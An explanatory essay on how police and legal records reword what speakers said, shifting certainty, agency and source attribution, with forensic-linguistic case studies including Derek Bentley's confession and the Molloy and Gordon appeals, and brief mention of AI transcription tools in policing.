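# How faithfully AI paraphrase keeps what a speaker meant in police, court and medical records

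## How a spoken account becomes a written record

Police officers, lawyers, judges and doctors do much of their work from written records of what other people said. A suspect answers questions, or a patient explains when the pain began, and someone produces a document that later readers use in place of the conversation. This is a kind of paraphrase, which covers any rewording meant to keep the meaning, including tidying, summarising and turning a conversation into a statement. Only people used to do this work, but language models, AI systems that generate text, now do some of it by summarising or rewriting transcripts.

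A paraphrase is faithful to the extent that it commits the speaker to the same claims as the speech did, with the same certainty, the same account of who did what, and the same indication of who said it first. An error in any of these seldom matters much in conversation, where the speaker can object, but in a case file it may stay for years, and strangers will judge the speaker by it.

### From the interview to the courtroom

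Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, police in England and Wales must audio-record nearly all interviews with suspects. Before that, officers wrote the record themselves, often from notes and memory, and some of these records were disputed for years, including Derek Bentley's confession. Today a police typist works from the recording. According to *For the Record* (Richardson, Haworth and Deamer, 2022), the typist may transcribe every turn in the most serious cases, but far more often produces an abridged record, which gives the parts that seem important word for word and condenses the rest. If the case will probably never reach court, a short summary is enough. Deciding what is important takes legal judgement, but Haworth, Tompkinson and colleagues (2023), in an article also called *For the Record*, studied one force and found that its typists had no training in law or transcription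 and that it had no set procedure for checking their work.

With a witness, an officer asks questions and writes a first-person statement while the witness is still in the room. Usually nobody records the conversation. The witness signs the statement, declaring that the facts in it are true, and later testifies in person. If the testimony differs materially from the statement, the opposing lawyer can apply to put the statement in evidence. For vulnerable and intimidated witnesses, the court can watch a video of their interview instead.

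Dutch police write the suspect's statement during the interrogation. *Institutional and Academic Transcripts of Police Interrogations* (Komter, 2022) draws on 34 audio-recorded interrogations about ordinary street crime. An officer working alone asks a question, hears the answer, types, and asks the next question. The suspect cannot tell what the officer is typing, and reads and signs the statement only at the end.

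The wording can change again at the last step, when the record is used in court. English law treats the recording of a suspect's interview as the evidence, but as Haworth (2020) explains in *Police interviews as evidence*, courts rarely play it. Instead, a police witness reads the interviewer's part of the transcript aloud and the prosecution lawyer reads the defendant's. Haworth traced one answer given by Harold Shipman, the doctor convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 patients, when police asked whether he kept drugs at his surgery. On the recording, as Haworth transcribed it, Shipman said: "I don't keep any drugs if you're talking about controlled drugs." That was a lie, since a search of his home found diamorphine. The police transcript has "I've given your drugs. Are you talking about controlled drugs?", which makes him sound as if he had already cooperated. According to the official trial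 transcript, prosecution counsel quoted it as "I have given you all the drugs". The added "all" turned the answer into a false claim that he had handed over every drug, whereas Shipman had falsely denied keeping controlled drugs.

Software is now used at several of these steps. In *Cambridgeshire Police launches AI crime reporting system*, Elworthy (2026) describes a pilot in which residents can report some non-emergency crimes in a conversation with an AI system instead of an interview with an officer. Speech recognition, which turns recorded speech into text, can produce notes and transcripts. Probation officers use an AI transcription tool called Justice Transcribe, the subject of the National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement*. Police have also used generative AI to prepare statements for court, but in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, Thorne (2026) reports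 that forces in England and Wales have had to suspend this and some other uses amid concern about accuracy and provenance. The speaker still signs the record. The best evidence on how real testimony changes in writing still comes from studies of human writers, and all the research described below is of this kind.

### Kinds of record

A verbatim transcript is intended to keep every word, including hesitations and repetitions. A tidied transcript keeps the speakers and the order of their turns but drops false starts and corrects the grammar. A summary gives the content in the summariser's words, and even in a short one the summariser has to choose a verb to report what was said. Haworth, Tompkinson and colleagues point out that "said", "claimed" and "insisted" each give the same answer a different reading. A first-person statement, such as a witness statement, is also a summary, but the officer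 or lawyer who composes it writes "I" for the speaker and normally leaves out the questions.

Real documents mix these forms. The English abridged record switches between transcript and summary, sometimes within a page. In *The Suspect's Statement* (2019), Komter describes a Dutch hybrid in which the suspect appears to narrate the interrogation in a monologue, with phrases like "you ask me" scattered through it. It reads oddly, but it leaves a trace of the questions.

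Courts often take the first-person statement for the speaker's own words. Dutch law encourages this by requiring officers to use the suspect's "own words" as far as possible. Komter began this line of research after watching judges read out sentences from police reports that no one would have spoken in that form, and found that the judges still held suspects to them. The document's layout partly explains why. It omits the questions, so the answers look like a story the suspect volunteered, and it has a signature at the bottom. Dutch officers also write under an oath of office, which gives the report weight. Komter suggests that legal professionals also take the text at face value simply so they can get on with deciding the case, and admits that linguists treat their own transcripts in much the same way.

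In 1992 two barristers in England, Anthony Heaton-Armstrong and David Wolchover, called it a "fiction" that witness statements are mostly "the product of straight dictation". In *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence*, Milne, Nunan and colleagues (2022) compared recordings of 15 witness and victim interviews, mostly about thefts, with the statements that officers wrote and the interviewees signed. All 15 statements differed from what the person had said, most often because they left things out. The sample is small and the interviews date from around 2001, but Milne and colleagues argue that practice has hardly changed since. Richardson and colleagues observe that when such a discrepancy comes up at trial, it counts against the witness rather than the record.

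### Hedges, agency and source attribution

Much rewording is harmless, but changes to expressed certainty, agency or source attribution are more serious because they alter what the speaker has to answer for. Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds, whether or not its claims are true. It depends heavily on hedges, which are words or phrases that weaken commitment to a claim, such as "I think", "maybe" or "sort of". Agency is how a sentence presents someone as causing or intending an event, as in "I dropped it" compared with "it fell". Source attribution is what a text shows about who first said something and whether the speaker volunteered it or was answering a question.

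Suppose a man in a bar has a cut on his forehead, and an officer asks another customer, "Did the glass hit him?" The customer answers, "Um, yeah, I think so. It fell off the bar." A careful written statement might read, "Asked whether the glass hit him, I said I thought so. It fell off the bar." Each version below changes one feature of this statement.

| Invented rewrite | Feature changed | Result |
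|---|---|---|
| "Asked whether the glass hit him, I said yes. It fell off the bar." | Hedge | A belief becomes a firm claim |
| "Asked whether the glass hit him, I said I thought so. I knocked it off the bar." | Agency | A mishap becomes something the speaker did |
| "I think the glass hit him. It fell off the bar." | Source attribution | The officer's suggestion becomes the speaker's own |

The third is the hardest to spot, because every claim in it is one the customer accepted.

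All three kinds of change occur in real interviews. For *Recruiting frontstage entextualisation*, Rock (2017) sat in on 25 police interviews with witnesses in England and Wales, and looked closely at one officer who spoke his draft aloud as he wrote. A pub worker told him, in a questioning tone, that a group had come in "about half two", and added "I would say". The officer wrote "at about 2.30pm", keeping "about" but dropping "I would say". The difference probably didn't matter, but a rewrite meant to preserve meaning had made the witness sound slightly surer, which is a small certainty distortion.

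Milne and colleagues give an example of a change in agency. A witness said that "one of them" was carrying a television, but the statement reads "They were carrying TV", which attributes one person's act to a group. Another of Rock's interviews shows a problem with source attribution. A hospital security guard described a drunken man as "being abusive". The officer suggested "threatening?", the guard repeated the word, and it went into the statement. The guard may well have thought the man was threatening. Rock notes that the word could have come from earlier talk, from the legal definition of an offence, or from the officer's head, and a reader of the statement cannot tell that the officer suggested it.

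Many such changes come with institutional register, the wording typical of an institution's documents. The same guard said "we walked back on the hospital site", and the officer wrote that they "returned" onto hospital "premises", which mostly changes the tone. But where the guard had said of the man "he comes back on again", the officer proposed "followed us", which implies a purpose that coming back does not. The guard accepted the phrase and built on it, so it may have been what he meant. A signature alone is weaker evidence that the wording matches what the witness meant. Witnesses in Milne and colleagues' sample signed statements in which "few of the lads" had become "gang of youths", and in which the officer had added "There were no obstructions to my view", which the witness had never mentioned.

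### What the speaker meant

Speaker intent is what the speaker meant to assert and how firmly. Nobody can observe it directly. People can observe only what the speaker said and what a reader later infers from the page, and either can differ from the intent. The customer in the invented example who said "I think so" may have been nearly certain and merely polite, or he may have been guessing. A reader who sees only "I said yes" will infer certainty in both cases. Anyone judging a record's faithfulness therefore has to rely on three usable stand-ins for intent: the recording, its context, and the speaker's own correction.

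A recording can settle some questions that a transcript leaves open. One transcript in Haworth, Tompkinson and colleagues' sample of real interviews reads "he met someone knew". The speaker meant either "someone he knew" or "someone new", which are close to opposites. Word error rate, the usual score for speech recognition, would count one error either way. The transcript alone cannot show which reading is right, but a listener has a fair chance of hearing whether the speaker said "he" before "knew".

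Correctly transcribed words can still mislead when they are separated from their context. A suspect in the same sample had no memory of the act, and said that if there was enough evidence he would put his hands up and say "yeah I've done it". The typist put those last four words in a separate box, with a time beside them. They look like a confession unless they are read with the half-sentence in the box above.

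The speaker's own correction is sometimes the best of the three. In Rock's study, an officer began to write that something had happened by the cigarette "kiosk", and the witness immediately told him it was a machine. She could correct him because he was saying the words aloud as he wrote. Most of the officers in the study wrote in silence, which left corrections until the witness signed the statement, and correction at that stage seems to work badly. Milne and colleagues cite research in which witnesses failed to notice that someone had covertly altered their statements. In Komter's Dutch recordings, no suspect complained that something was missing. A further problem with corrections made months later, at trial, is that the speaker by then has an interest in the outcome.

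A record that includes everything is not necessarily the safest, as hesitations show. The "um" in the invented answer might signal doubt or only the effort of finding words, and a long silence may mean only that the witness is looking at a photograph. Readers can't tell which from a transcript, where the "um" has the same weight as any other word. Haworth, Tompkinson and colleagues report an experiment in which 30 people listened to a three-minute clip of a real interview with a murder suspect and 30 others read a transcript with as much detail as the researchers could include while keeping it legible. The readers found the suspect more nervous and more defensive, and were less likely to think he was telling the truth. A second experiment with 250 people, using the same interview, found the same pattern. Because both experiments involved only one suspect, the size of the effect could be peculiar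 to him, but they show that a full and careful transcript can leave a worse impression of a speaker than the recording does.

Leaving hesitations out can change the meaning of an account, because some of them express doubt. Replacing them with ambiguous marks does not help much either. The police typists used a row of dots for silence, overlapping talk, a speaker breaking off, and the change from summary to transcript, and officers interpreted the dots differently.

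### The case for rewriting

Raw transcripts are long and hard to read. Richardson and colleagues accept that a summary is often more useful than a full transcript to people in the legal system, who are short of time. A linguist's transcript, which marks pauses and overlaps, is even less useful to anyone without the training. Paper is still more practical than a recording in some ways, because a lawyer can mark a passage and send the whole court to page 251, a third of the way down, as the prosecution did in the Shipman trial. Police forces could not afford full transcripts of every interview, and many cases involve a minor offence and no disputed facts.

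Institutions also need accounts to be organized. People rarely tell a story in order and make the relevant parts prominent, and lawyers complain that video interviews are rambling and out of sequence. Dutch judges, whatever the law says about a suspect's own words, are content with a factual account of what the suspect told the police. Software has an obvious appeal for this work. Scottish Legal News, in *England: AI transcription tool saves probation officers time*, reports a National Audit Office estimate that the transcription tool Justice Transcribe could save 450,000 staff hours a year.

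Rewriting can also help the speaker. An experienced officer knows which details will matter legally and a witness does not, so Rock is willing to see the change of register as translation on the witness's behalf as well as a loss of the witness's voice. Some witnesses told Rock that they were "glad to get it down on paper". The benefit was clearest, though, when the officer let the witness hear each sentence as he wrote it, which takes time. Efficiency is a weaker argument in the courtroom, where Richardson and colleagues point out that reading a transcript aloud can take longer than playing the recording.

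## The confession of Derek Bentley

In November 1952 an officer at a London police station wrote down a statement by Derek Bentley, who was 19 and could barely read. The statement helped convict him of murder. In *… and then …* (2006), the forensic linguist Malcolm Coulthard argues that parts of it were answers to police questions, although officers had sworn that Bentley dictated it without help.

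Lancaster University's *Case notes*, by the linguist Claire Hardaker, describe the night's events. Bentley and Christopher Craig, who was 16, climbed onto the roof of a warehouse in Croydon to burgle it. Craig had a revolver. A child in a house opposite saw them, and her father called the police. Detective Sergeant Frederick Fairfax reached the roof and grabbed Bentley, and Craig shot Fairfax in the shoulder. About fifteen minutes later, Craig shot Police Constable Sidney Miles dead. Bentley was under arrest at the time and was not trying to use the knife and knuckleduster he was carrying.

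To convict Bentley of murdering Miles, the jury had to be sure that he knew Craig had a gun and that he had encouraged Craig to use it. As evidence of encouragement, police officers swore that Bentley had shouted "Let him have it, Chris" before Craig fired at Fairfax. Bentley and Craig both denied this. The barrister Geoffrey Watson (2016), in *Let him have it*, points out that the words, if Bentley said them, could also have meant that Craig should hand over the gun. To show that Bentley knew about the gun, the prosecution had a sentence from his statement: "I did not know he was going to use the gun."

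The jury took 75 minutes to convict Craig and Bentley, and recommended mercy for Bentley. Craig was too young for the death penalty, but Bentley was hanged on 28 January 1953.

Bentley signed the statement, but he could not have read what the officer had written. A prison doctor who examined him before the trial noted that he could not recognise all the letters of the alphabet.

### Questions turned into a monologue

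Police at the time had two ways of taking down a suspect's account. They could interview him and had to write out their questions and his answers in longhand, word for word. Or they could take a statement, which the suspect wrote himself or dictated to an officer, who was not supposed to ask substantive questions. Three officers swore that Bentley had dictated his statement unaided. Bentley said that parts of it were his answers to police questions, written up as if he had volunteered them.

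Officers did sometimes work this way. Coulthard quotes a senior policeman, Hannam, explaining the method in court a year later in another murder case. Hannam would ask "Do you say on that Sunday you wore your shoes?", the suspect would say yes, and the statement would read "On that Sunday I wore my shoes".

The officer only has to change "you" to "I", turn the question into a statement and leave out the fact that anyone asked. As with the glass in the bar, the suspect did accept the claim, but the record no longer shows that it came from the officer or that the officer chose when to bring the subject up.

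When the suspect answers no, the same procedure produces a denial. Hardaker suggests that an officer might have asked Bentley "Did you know he was going to use the gun?" and turned his one-word reply into the sentence that the prosecution used.

Many such conversions leave no trace. A reader might find it slightly odd that the sentence about the shoes opens with "On that Sunday", but would be unlikely to guess its history. Later researchers have compared statements with recorded interviews, but nobody recorded Bentley at the police station, so Coulthard had to look for sentences that make better sense as answers than as parts of a story.

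Coulthard looked mainly at denials. An endless number of things did not happen in any story, so a storyteller normally mentions one of them only if the listener might otherwise assume it happened. In an ordinary example from Bentley's statement, two friends called at his house, and he did not answer the door or speak to them, which a listener might have expected him to do. Denials are also fairly rare. He cites the linguist Michael Halliday's finding that positive clauses are eight times as common as negative ones.

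Coulthard, who numbered the statement's 44 sentences, argues that two of its denials serve no purpose in the story, because nothing later depends on them. Sentence 17, partway through the account of the climb up the drainpipe, reads "Up to then Chris had not said anything". Sentence 27, just after Craig's first shot, reads "There was nobody else there at the time". A policeman would have good reason to ask whether Craig had said anything on the way up, or who else was on the roof when he fired. Coulthard suggests that an officer did ask, and wrote up each negative answer as a sentence of Bentley's.

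Sentence 27 is a better example than sentence 17. Coulthard says that Craig does not begin to talk once the two are on the roof, but Craig does speak in sentence 20, saying "It's a copper, hide behind here". Sentence 17 could be a clumsy way of leading up to that remark.

In sentences 39 to 42, near the end, Bentley also stops telling the story and lists what he knew. He knew they were going to break in, but not what they would steal. He did not know Craig had a gun until Craig fired it, and he now knows that the policeman is dead. Coulthard thinks these sentences are most easily explained as replies to a series of questions. Doctors had given Bentley a mental age of about 11, and it is hard to imagine him working through such a list unprompted.

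Other parts of the statement sound like someone talking freely. Bentley corrects himself early on with "I mean", and adds a second policeman at the end with "I should have mentioned". These passages are consistent with Coulthard's view, since he claims only that part of the statement was dialogue.

### "The gun"

The trial judge, Lord Chief Justice Goddard, put much weight in his summing-up on sentence 23, the one about the gun. It comes before any policeman reaches the roof in the story, and it has "the gun" where Bentley might have said "a gun". In English, "the" usually means the speaker has a particular, known thing in mind. Goddard told the jury that Bentley must therefore have known about Craig's gun well before Craig used it.

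Both halves of this inference assume that Bentley chose the words and their position in the statement. If an officer instead interrupted his story to ask whether he had known that Craig was going to use the gun, the position of the sentence shows only when the officer asked. The officer would also naturally have said "the gun", because everyone in the room already knew that Craig had shot a policeman with one. By answering no, Bentley would have accepted that there had been a gun that evening, but not that he had known about it beforehand.

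The context of the sentence supports Coulthard's reading. The sentence comes while the two are waiting behind a shelter, just before a plain-clothes policeman climbs the drainpipe, whereas a remark about not expecting the gun would fit next to a shot. Bentley also flatly denies knowing about the gun in sentence 41: "I did not know Chris had one until he shot." The two sentences agree on Coulthard's reading, but on the judge's, Bentley contradicted himself within a few hundred words. If Coulthard is right, omitting a question was enough to turn a denial into an admission, without any false words in the record.

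Sentences 17 and 27 make it more likely that officers were asking questions, but they cannot prove that sentence 23 answered one. But the judge's reading is weak even if Bentley did dictate the sentence. He was speaking after the shooting to people who knew about it, and could have said "the gun" because they all knew which one he meant.

### Counting "then"

Coulthard's other evidence is the style of the statement. He noticed how often the word "then" occurs and suspected that it came from the police, who have a professional interest in the order of events. He counted the word in three statements by ordinary witnesses and three by police officers, some of them from the Bentley case, and checked the result against the spoken part of COBUILD, a large collection of everyday English.

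| Text | Length in words | "Then" | "I then" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley's statement | 588 | 11 (one in 53) | 3 |
| Three ordinary witness statements | about 930 | 1 | 0 |
| Three police officers' statements | about 2,270 | 29 (one in 78) | 9 in a single statement of 980 words |
| COBUILD spoken English | about 1.5 million | 3,164 (about one in 500) | 9 |

The position of "then" in Bentley's statement is more distinctive than its frequency. People in the COBUILD recordings said "then I" ten times as often as "I then". In Bentley's statement, "then" follows the subject seven times, as in "Chris then jumped over and I followed". "I then" is roughly 850 times as frequent in the statement as in the recordings. Coulthard also looked at the shorthand record of the trial, in which a police officer said "he was then charged" and Bentley said "and then we came back up".

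The statement also has the everyday pattern in places, as in "Then someone in a garden on the opposite side shone a torch". One would expect a mixture of the two patterns if an officer had reworded some of what Bentley said and left the rest alone.

These samples are tiny. One "then" in 930 words could easily come from people who use it once every 300 words on average, although even that would be far below the rate in Bentley's statement. Three officers are too few to represent the whole police force. COBUILD is much larger, but it records general conversation, and people telling a story in order probably need "then" more often than people chatting. Hardaker adds that officers may have interfered with the ordinary witness statements too. If so, Coulthard's contrast would have been harder to find, because police wording should have raised the witnesses' count. But it would also mean that officers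 can write a statement without using "then" unusually often.

Larger samples would still show only who worded the statement. An officer who hears "then we got the bus" and writes "Chris Craig and I then caught a bus to Croydon" has changed the register but nothing that mattered to the case. Language models also change the style of what they rewrite, which doesn't necessarily change the claims. Sentence 23 doesn't contain "then", so the counts bear on it indirectly, by making it hard to believe the officers who swore that they had taken down Bentley's own words.

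Hardaker goes further and presumes that the police altered the statement to contain whatever they needed. The counts don't support that, and the statement itself is some evidence against it. Officers inventing a confession would probably not have left in Bentley's denial that he knew about the gun.

### What the Court of Appeal decided

Bentley's family campaigned for more than forty years to clear his name. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, sent the case back to the Court of Appeal in 1997, and the court quashed the conviction in July 1998. Coulthard describes the evidence behind the successful appeal as "in large part linguistic", but the court based its decision on other grounds.

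The main ground for the 1998 decision was Goddard's summing-up. According to Watson, the court found that Goddard had not properly explained that the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and could well have left the jury thinking that Bentley had to prove his innocence. Goddard praised the "highest gallantry" of the police and called Bentley's knife a dagger. *Natural justice kept by stander's case alive*, in The Irish Times, reports that he spoke for 45 minutes and gave Bentley's defence two sentences. Lord Bingham, by then Lord Chief Justice, held that the summing-up was "such as to deny the appellant that fair trial" to which every citizen has a right (quoted by the legal blogger obiterj, 2013). Two years later, in the Northern Irish judgment *Gordon, R v* (2000), Lord Chief Justice Carswell said that the Bentley decision "turned on the misdirections of the trial judge",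 which were deficient even by the standards of 1952.

Watson reports that the court admitted new expert opinion that the language of the statement did not fit other samples of Bentley's speech and that some phrases were "redolent of police usage". Watson agrees with the experts but picks a poor example, the caution at the head of the statement, which is standard wording that Bentley could not have been expected to compose. There was also fresh psychiatric evidence, which the CCRC's case summary, *bentley derek*, describes as relevant to interpreting what Bentley had told the police.

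The linguistic evidence reached the court, and it may have made the police account harder to believe. But the faults in the summing-up were enough for the judges to quash the conviction, so they did not need to decide whether sentence 23 began as a question. The outcome therefore does not confirm Coulthard's analysis.

### Timothy Evans and Patrick Molloy

Before Coulthard, the linguist Jan Svartvik had looked for a change of style within a disputed confession. Timothy Evans had supposedly dictated four statements to the police, and parts of them incriminated him in the killing of his wife and baby daughter. In *The Evans Statements* (1968), Svartvik compared those parts with the ones nobody contested and found that their grammar was measurably different, as Coulthard recounts in *Author Identification, Idiolect and Linguistic Uniqueness* (2004).

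Svartvik's comparison has an advantage over the "then" counts because it compares passages from statements by the same man. Like those counts, though, it cannot show that the incriminating passages were false. A difference in grammar can show only that they were produced differently, perhaps through questions or an officer's rewording. The strongest reason to think they were false is the discovery that Evans's landlord, John Christie, had murdered both victims.

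In Patrick Molloy's case, the suspected conversion was from monologue into dialogue, the reverse of Bentley's. In 1978 someone shot dead a 13-year-old newspaper boy, Carl Bridgewater, at a farm in Staffordshire. Molloy's confession placed him and three other men there, and a jury convicted all four. He later said that he had spoken most of the words, but that a policeman standing behind him had told him what to say. To support the confession, the police produced a handwritten record of an interview they said had taken place immediately before it. Molloy said there had been no such interview.

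The two documents have very similar wording. In both, Molloy "had been drinking and cannot remember the exact time", and the other men "all looked shocked and were shouting at each other". Coulthard found that every word in the statement also occurs in the interview record. At the trial, the prosecution took the similarity as a sign of reliability, since Molloy had apparently told the same story twice in the same way.

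People do not normally repeat themselves in identical wording. In one experiment that Coulthard cites, people who had just taken part in a five-minute conversation could reproduce at most 5% of its wording. In another, which the psychologist Brian Clifford ran for a different appeal, most people could repeat no more than 30 to 40% of a single 24-word utterance. Neither experiment asked anyone to tell a story twice, which is what the prosecution said Molloy had done, but the results still make it very unlikely that he produced sentence after sentence in identical form.

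Identical wording shows that one document came from the other, or both from a third. It does not show which came first. An officer with genuine interview notes in front of him might have copied from them when he wrote the statement. For the direction of copying, Coulthard relies on questions that fit their answers badly, as they might if someone had invented them afterwards to go between existing sentences:

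- After Molloy says that the men were shouting, the officer asks "Who said what?", where "Who was shouting?" would be more natural. The next answer begins "I heard Jimmy say".
- Asked whether he saw "the boy's body", Molloy replies "he was on the settee", although "it" would fit the question better. In the statement, "he" follows naturally from "the body of the boy".
- Asked "What happened then?", Molloy describes how he felt: "I was appalled and felt sick."

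In real interviews, too, answers don't always fit the questions, and a tired or frightened man may well answer a question by describing a feeling. "Who said what?" is harder to explain this way, because the word "said" presupposes an answer that the officer should not yet have heard.

No court ever tested this argument. Before the appeal, document examiners found impressions on the first page of Molloy's confession from another sheet, a statement in the name of Vincent Hickey, one of the other accused, with what appeared to be a forged signature. Molloy, who died in prison in 1981, had told his lawyers at the time of the trial that the police showed him such a statement before he confessed. As Lord Justice Roch explains in *Hickey & Ors, R v* (1997), the prosecution accepted that police deceit had probably produced the confession, and conceded that without it there could have been no case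 against Molloy for the killing.

### How far courts accept such evidence

*A failed appeal* (1997) reproduces written evidence based on this kind of analysis, which Coulthard gave to the Court of Appeal in late 1996. The judges did not find it compelling, although most of the linguists he consulted did.

He had more success in the *Gordon* case. Iain Hay Gordon, a young airman, stood trial in 1953 for the murder of Patricia Curran, a judge's daughter, near Belfast. The evidence against him centred on a long confession, which two senior officers swore he had dictated. When the trial judge pressed one of them, the officer said he was positive that the only question anyone had asked Gordon was how to spell the name of a newsagent's. When an appeal court heard the case in 2000, the judges had reports from Coulthard, the psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson and an expert for the Crown, and all three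 cast doubt on the officers' account.

Carswell thought that proof of questioning would have substantially damaged the officers' credibility, and that the trial judge might well have been less willing to admit the confession. But the court had a stronger reason to rule it out. A detective had questioned Gordon at length about his sex life on the morning of the confession, and the court thought it likely that this had sapped his will to stay silent. The Crown did not try to defend the confession. As in Bentley's case, the linguistic evidence supported the result but was not the main reason for it.

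Gordon's confession also contains an unusual number of hedges. He said he "probably" pulled the body through the bushes, that he "may have" caught Curran by the throat, and that he believed he had stabbed her "once or twice", though she had 37 stab wounds. Gudjonsson and a second expert, Michael Kopelman, took this vagueness as a sign that Gordon had no clear memory of the event. If the detective had removed the hedges, the confession would have looked more certain, and the experts would have had less reason to doubt it.

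In English law, linguistic expertise is admissible to cast doubt on a challenged confession, but not to attack a person's credibility about the accuracy of his records, according to the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association's summary of *R V ROBIN ANTHONY BURTON (2002)*. This distinction would be awkward to apply to Bentley, because anyone who argues that his statement contains hidden questions also contradicts the officers who swore that they asked none. Coulthard goes further, suggesting that the police wording in the statement undermines the officers' evidence about "Let him have it, Chris". That may be a fair point for a barrister to make, but it concerns honesty and memory, on which a linguist has no special expertise.

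Lord Justice Rose, one of the judges in *Burton*, also presided over the appeal of Robert Brown in 2003. Much like Bentley, Brown said that an officer had asked him questions, that he had only replied "Yes", and that the police had written this up as a monologue. He also said that they had later made up the record of a separate interview. Coulthard noticed that the sentence "I asked her if I could carry her bags" occurred in both documents. He found no other instance of it on Google, and he planned to use such searches to show the judges how rarely even ordinary wording recurs by chance. Brown's barrister called the idea whimsical and dropped it. Coulthard's other linguistic evidence did go before the judges, who by his account accepted it and allowed the appeal.

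According to Coulthard, British courts mainly ask whether an expert has the relevant knowledge. Under the American *Daubert* test, which the US Supreme Court set out in 1993, courts also consider the expert's method, including whether anyone has tested it and how often it is wrong. Coulthard believes his methods would pass, but he concedes that the error rate is perhaps the most difficult part. He says he knows of no errors in plagiarism cases, but that is not a measured error rate. To measure the error rate for detecting hidden questions, a researcher would need recordings of people giving statements, some by dictation and some by question and answer, and would have to test how often a linguist could tell them apart from the written text alone.

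## Police interviews compared with the reports written from them

Coulthard argued from the written text alone that Bentley's statement hid police questions. Researchers in Sweden, England and the Netherlands have compared recordings of police interviews with the reports officers wrote from them, so they could see which questions the officers left out and how they changed the wording. Most of this evidence comes from real testimony, and human officers wrote all the reports.

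### Questions and quotation marks in Swedish reports

Linda Jönsson's thesis *On being heard in court trials and police interrogations* (1988) draws on tape recordings of 40 criminal trials and 30 police interrogations. Jönsson compared recorded interrogations with the written reports. On average, only 36% of the statements in a report came from the suspect's own account of events. The rest were answers to police questions or additions by the officer (Byrman and Byrman, *In evidence*, 2018).

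The other 64% combines suspects' answers to questions with additions. A suspect who answers a question has still said something, and officers often have to ask for a date or a sum of money that he did not think to mention. The additions are more worrying, because the suspect may never have said anything of the kind. A reader who assumes that the suspect volunteered the whole report will think he volunteered nearly three times as much as he did.

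Jönsson also found quotation marks around expressions that were the officer's own and that the suspect never used. A 1947 decree tells Swedish officers to reproduce what people say "as closely as possible to the spoken word", and to put quotation marks around anything they record verbatim. A reader who knows the rule will trust the quoted words more than the rest of the report. Officers also put quotation marks around slang to show that they would not talk that way themselves, although police guidelines advise against it. So the marks can mean that the suspect used those exact words, that the officer disapproves of them, or both.

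A later study, *Story generations* (Jönsson and Linell, 1991), compared the stories from interrogations about fraud, theft and shoplifting with the reports written afterwards. The reports used more formal wording, a change Rock also noticed in English witness statements.

### Utterance, source and framer

Byrman and Byrman collected 800 documents from 80 Swedish investigations of domestic violence and looked closely at five of the interview reports. In most cases nobody had recorded the interview, so their analysis can show where a reader cannot tell who said something, but not what the person actually said.

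They divide a report into utterances, which are units of meaning, usually clauses. The source of an utterance is the person the text presents as answerable for it. A framer is a phrase that explicitly names the source, such as "Maria says". Their main example is the report of a 15-minute telephone interview with a woman they call Maria. Her partner, Tony, was in custody because she had reported him for assaulting her.

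| Utterance in the report | Framer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| "this is not correct" | "Maria says" | Maria |
| "He hit her in the face." | None | Maria, by implication |
| "Maria has applied for a restraining order." | None | Maria or police files |
| A remark that the phone line kept failing | None | The officer |

Only the first of these has a framer identifying its source. The reader can easily work out the source from context for the phone line, but cannot do so for the restraining order.

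The passage about injuries matters more. Asked about them, Maria "says that it hurts when she breathes", and the report continues after a comma, "she has a red mark at her nose and on her lip". It is unclear whether "Maria says" also covers the red mark. A quick reader could think the officer saw the mark, which would make it stronger evidence, but the officer was on the telephone and saw nothing. Tony's report is clearer because it records that he showed his scratches to two named officers.

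The Swedish format does preserve some of the officer's questions. The officer asked how a restraining order would work when Maria and Tony lived at the same address. Maria replied, "I can't do that to Tony", and the officer added in brackets that she did not want an order. A reader can see that the officer raised the difficulty, and can question whether the conclusion was Maria's own. A first-person statement might have recorded only "I do not want a restraining order".

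Byrman and Byrman want officers to think about where they place a framer, such as "Maria said", and how much of the following text it covers. This seems a modest request when a report describes injuries. They do not ask officers to begin every sentence with a framer, which would make the report unreadable.

*‘She had it coming?’* (Ask, 2018) describes a Swedish court case that shows what can happen when the source is missing. A woman told police that a former boyfriend had kicked her on the thigh. According to the report of her interview, the bruise was "as big as a 5-krona coin". The report of her sister's interview has the same comparison, followed by "Perhaps a bit bigger". The district court found it remarkable that both sisters described the bruise the same way. It thought they might have agreed on what to say, treated the woman's testimony with caution, and acquitted the man.

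Neither report shows at that point who introduced the comparison to a coin. The sisters may both have thought of it, or an officer may have suggested it. It is a common way to describe a bruise, so they may well have used it independently. The prosecution in Patrick Molloy's case had taken identical wording as a sign that he was telling the truth, while the Swedish court took it as a sign of collusion. Both conclusions depend on the speakers having chosen the words themselves.

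### One account in several versions

In England, Rock (2001), in *The genesis of a witness statement*, followed a single account from the witness's first telling, through the versions given during the interview, to the interviewer's final text, which makes it possible to see when and how the wording changed. Walsh, Areh and colleagues (2022), in *When law enforcement interview witnesses and write their statements*, cite Rock's study as evidence that the officer and the witness can compose a statement together.

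Rock's later study of witness interviews quotes several such sessions. The officer whom Rock calls Pete spoke his drafts aloud, so the recordings show which words came from him and which from the witness. When Pete asked the pub worker whether a man had been drinking "all afternoon", which she could not know, she replied "about half two", and Pete wrote down the time instead. In the interview with the hospital security guard, Pete proposed writing that the drunken man "took no notice" when warned about his behaviour. The guard said "he carried on", and Pete wrote that instead. Rock thinks this version may have made the man's conduct sound more serious. If so, the change came from the guard, and what Pete wrote was faithful to what the guard said.

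At another point Pete began a sentence with "the alarm had been" and hesitated. The pub worker supplied "activated", a word that readers of a signed statement would probably attribute to a police officer. Witnesses too have some idea of how a statement should sound, so formal wording is weak evidence of who chose a word. This is another reason for caution about the style of Bentley's statement, although one word from one witness does not explain a pattern like "I then".

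One of the officers who wrote in silence interviewed a woman about a car accident. She said that her sister-in-law "had trouble getting the door open", got out, and had "a great big lump on her head". The officer wrote for about 12 seconds and then asked whether the sister-in-law had "difficulty in opening the rear door". The officer described the same event in more formal language and specified the rear door. The officer did not mention the lump, and the witness could not tell whether it was in the statement.

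Rock's examples show how wording changes, but not how often. Milne and colleagues sorted every detail in their 15 pairs of interviews and statements according to whether the officer had kept it, left it out, distorted it, contradicted it or added it. Across all the pairs, about two thirds of the details matched, but officers varied greatly. In the most faithful statement, 267 of 307 details matched the interview, while in the least faithful only 16 of 83 did, and the officer had left out 43. Another statement contained 105 details that the witness had never mentioned, about a fifth of the total.

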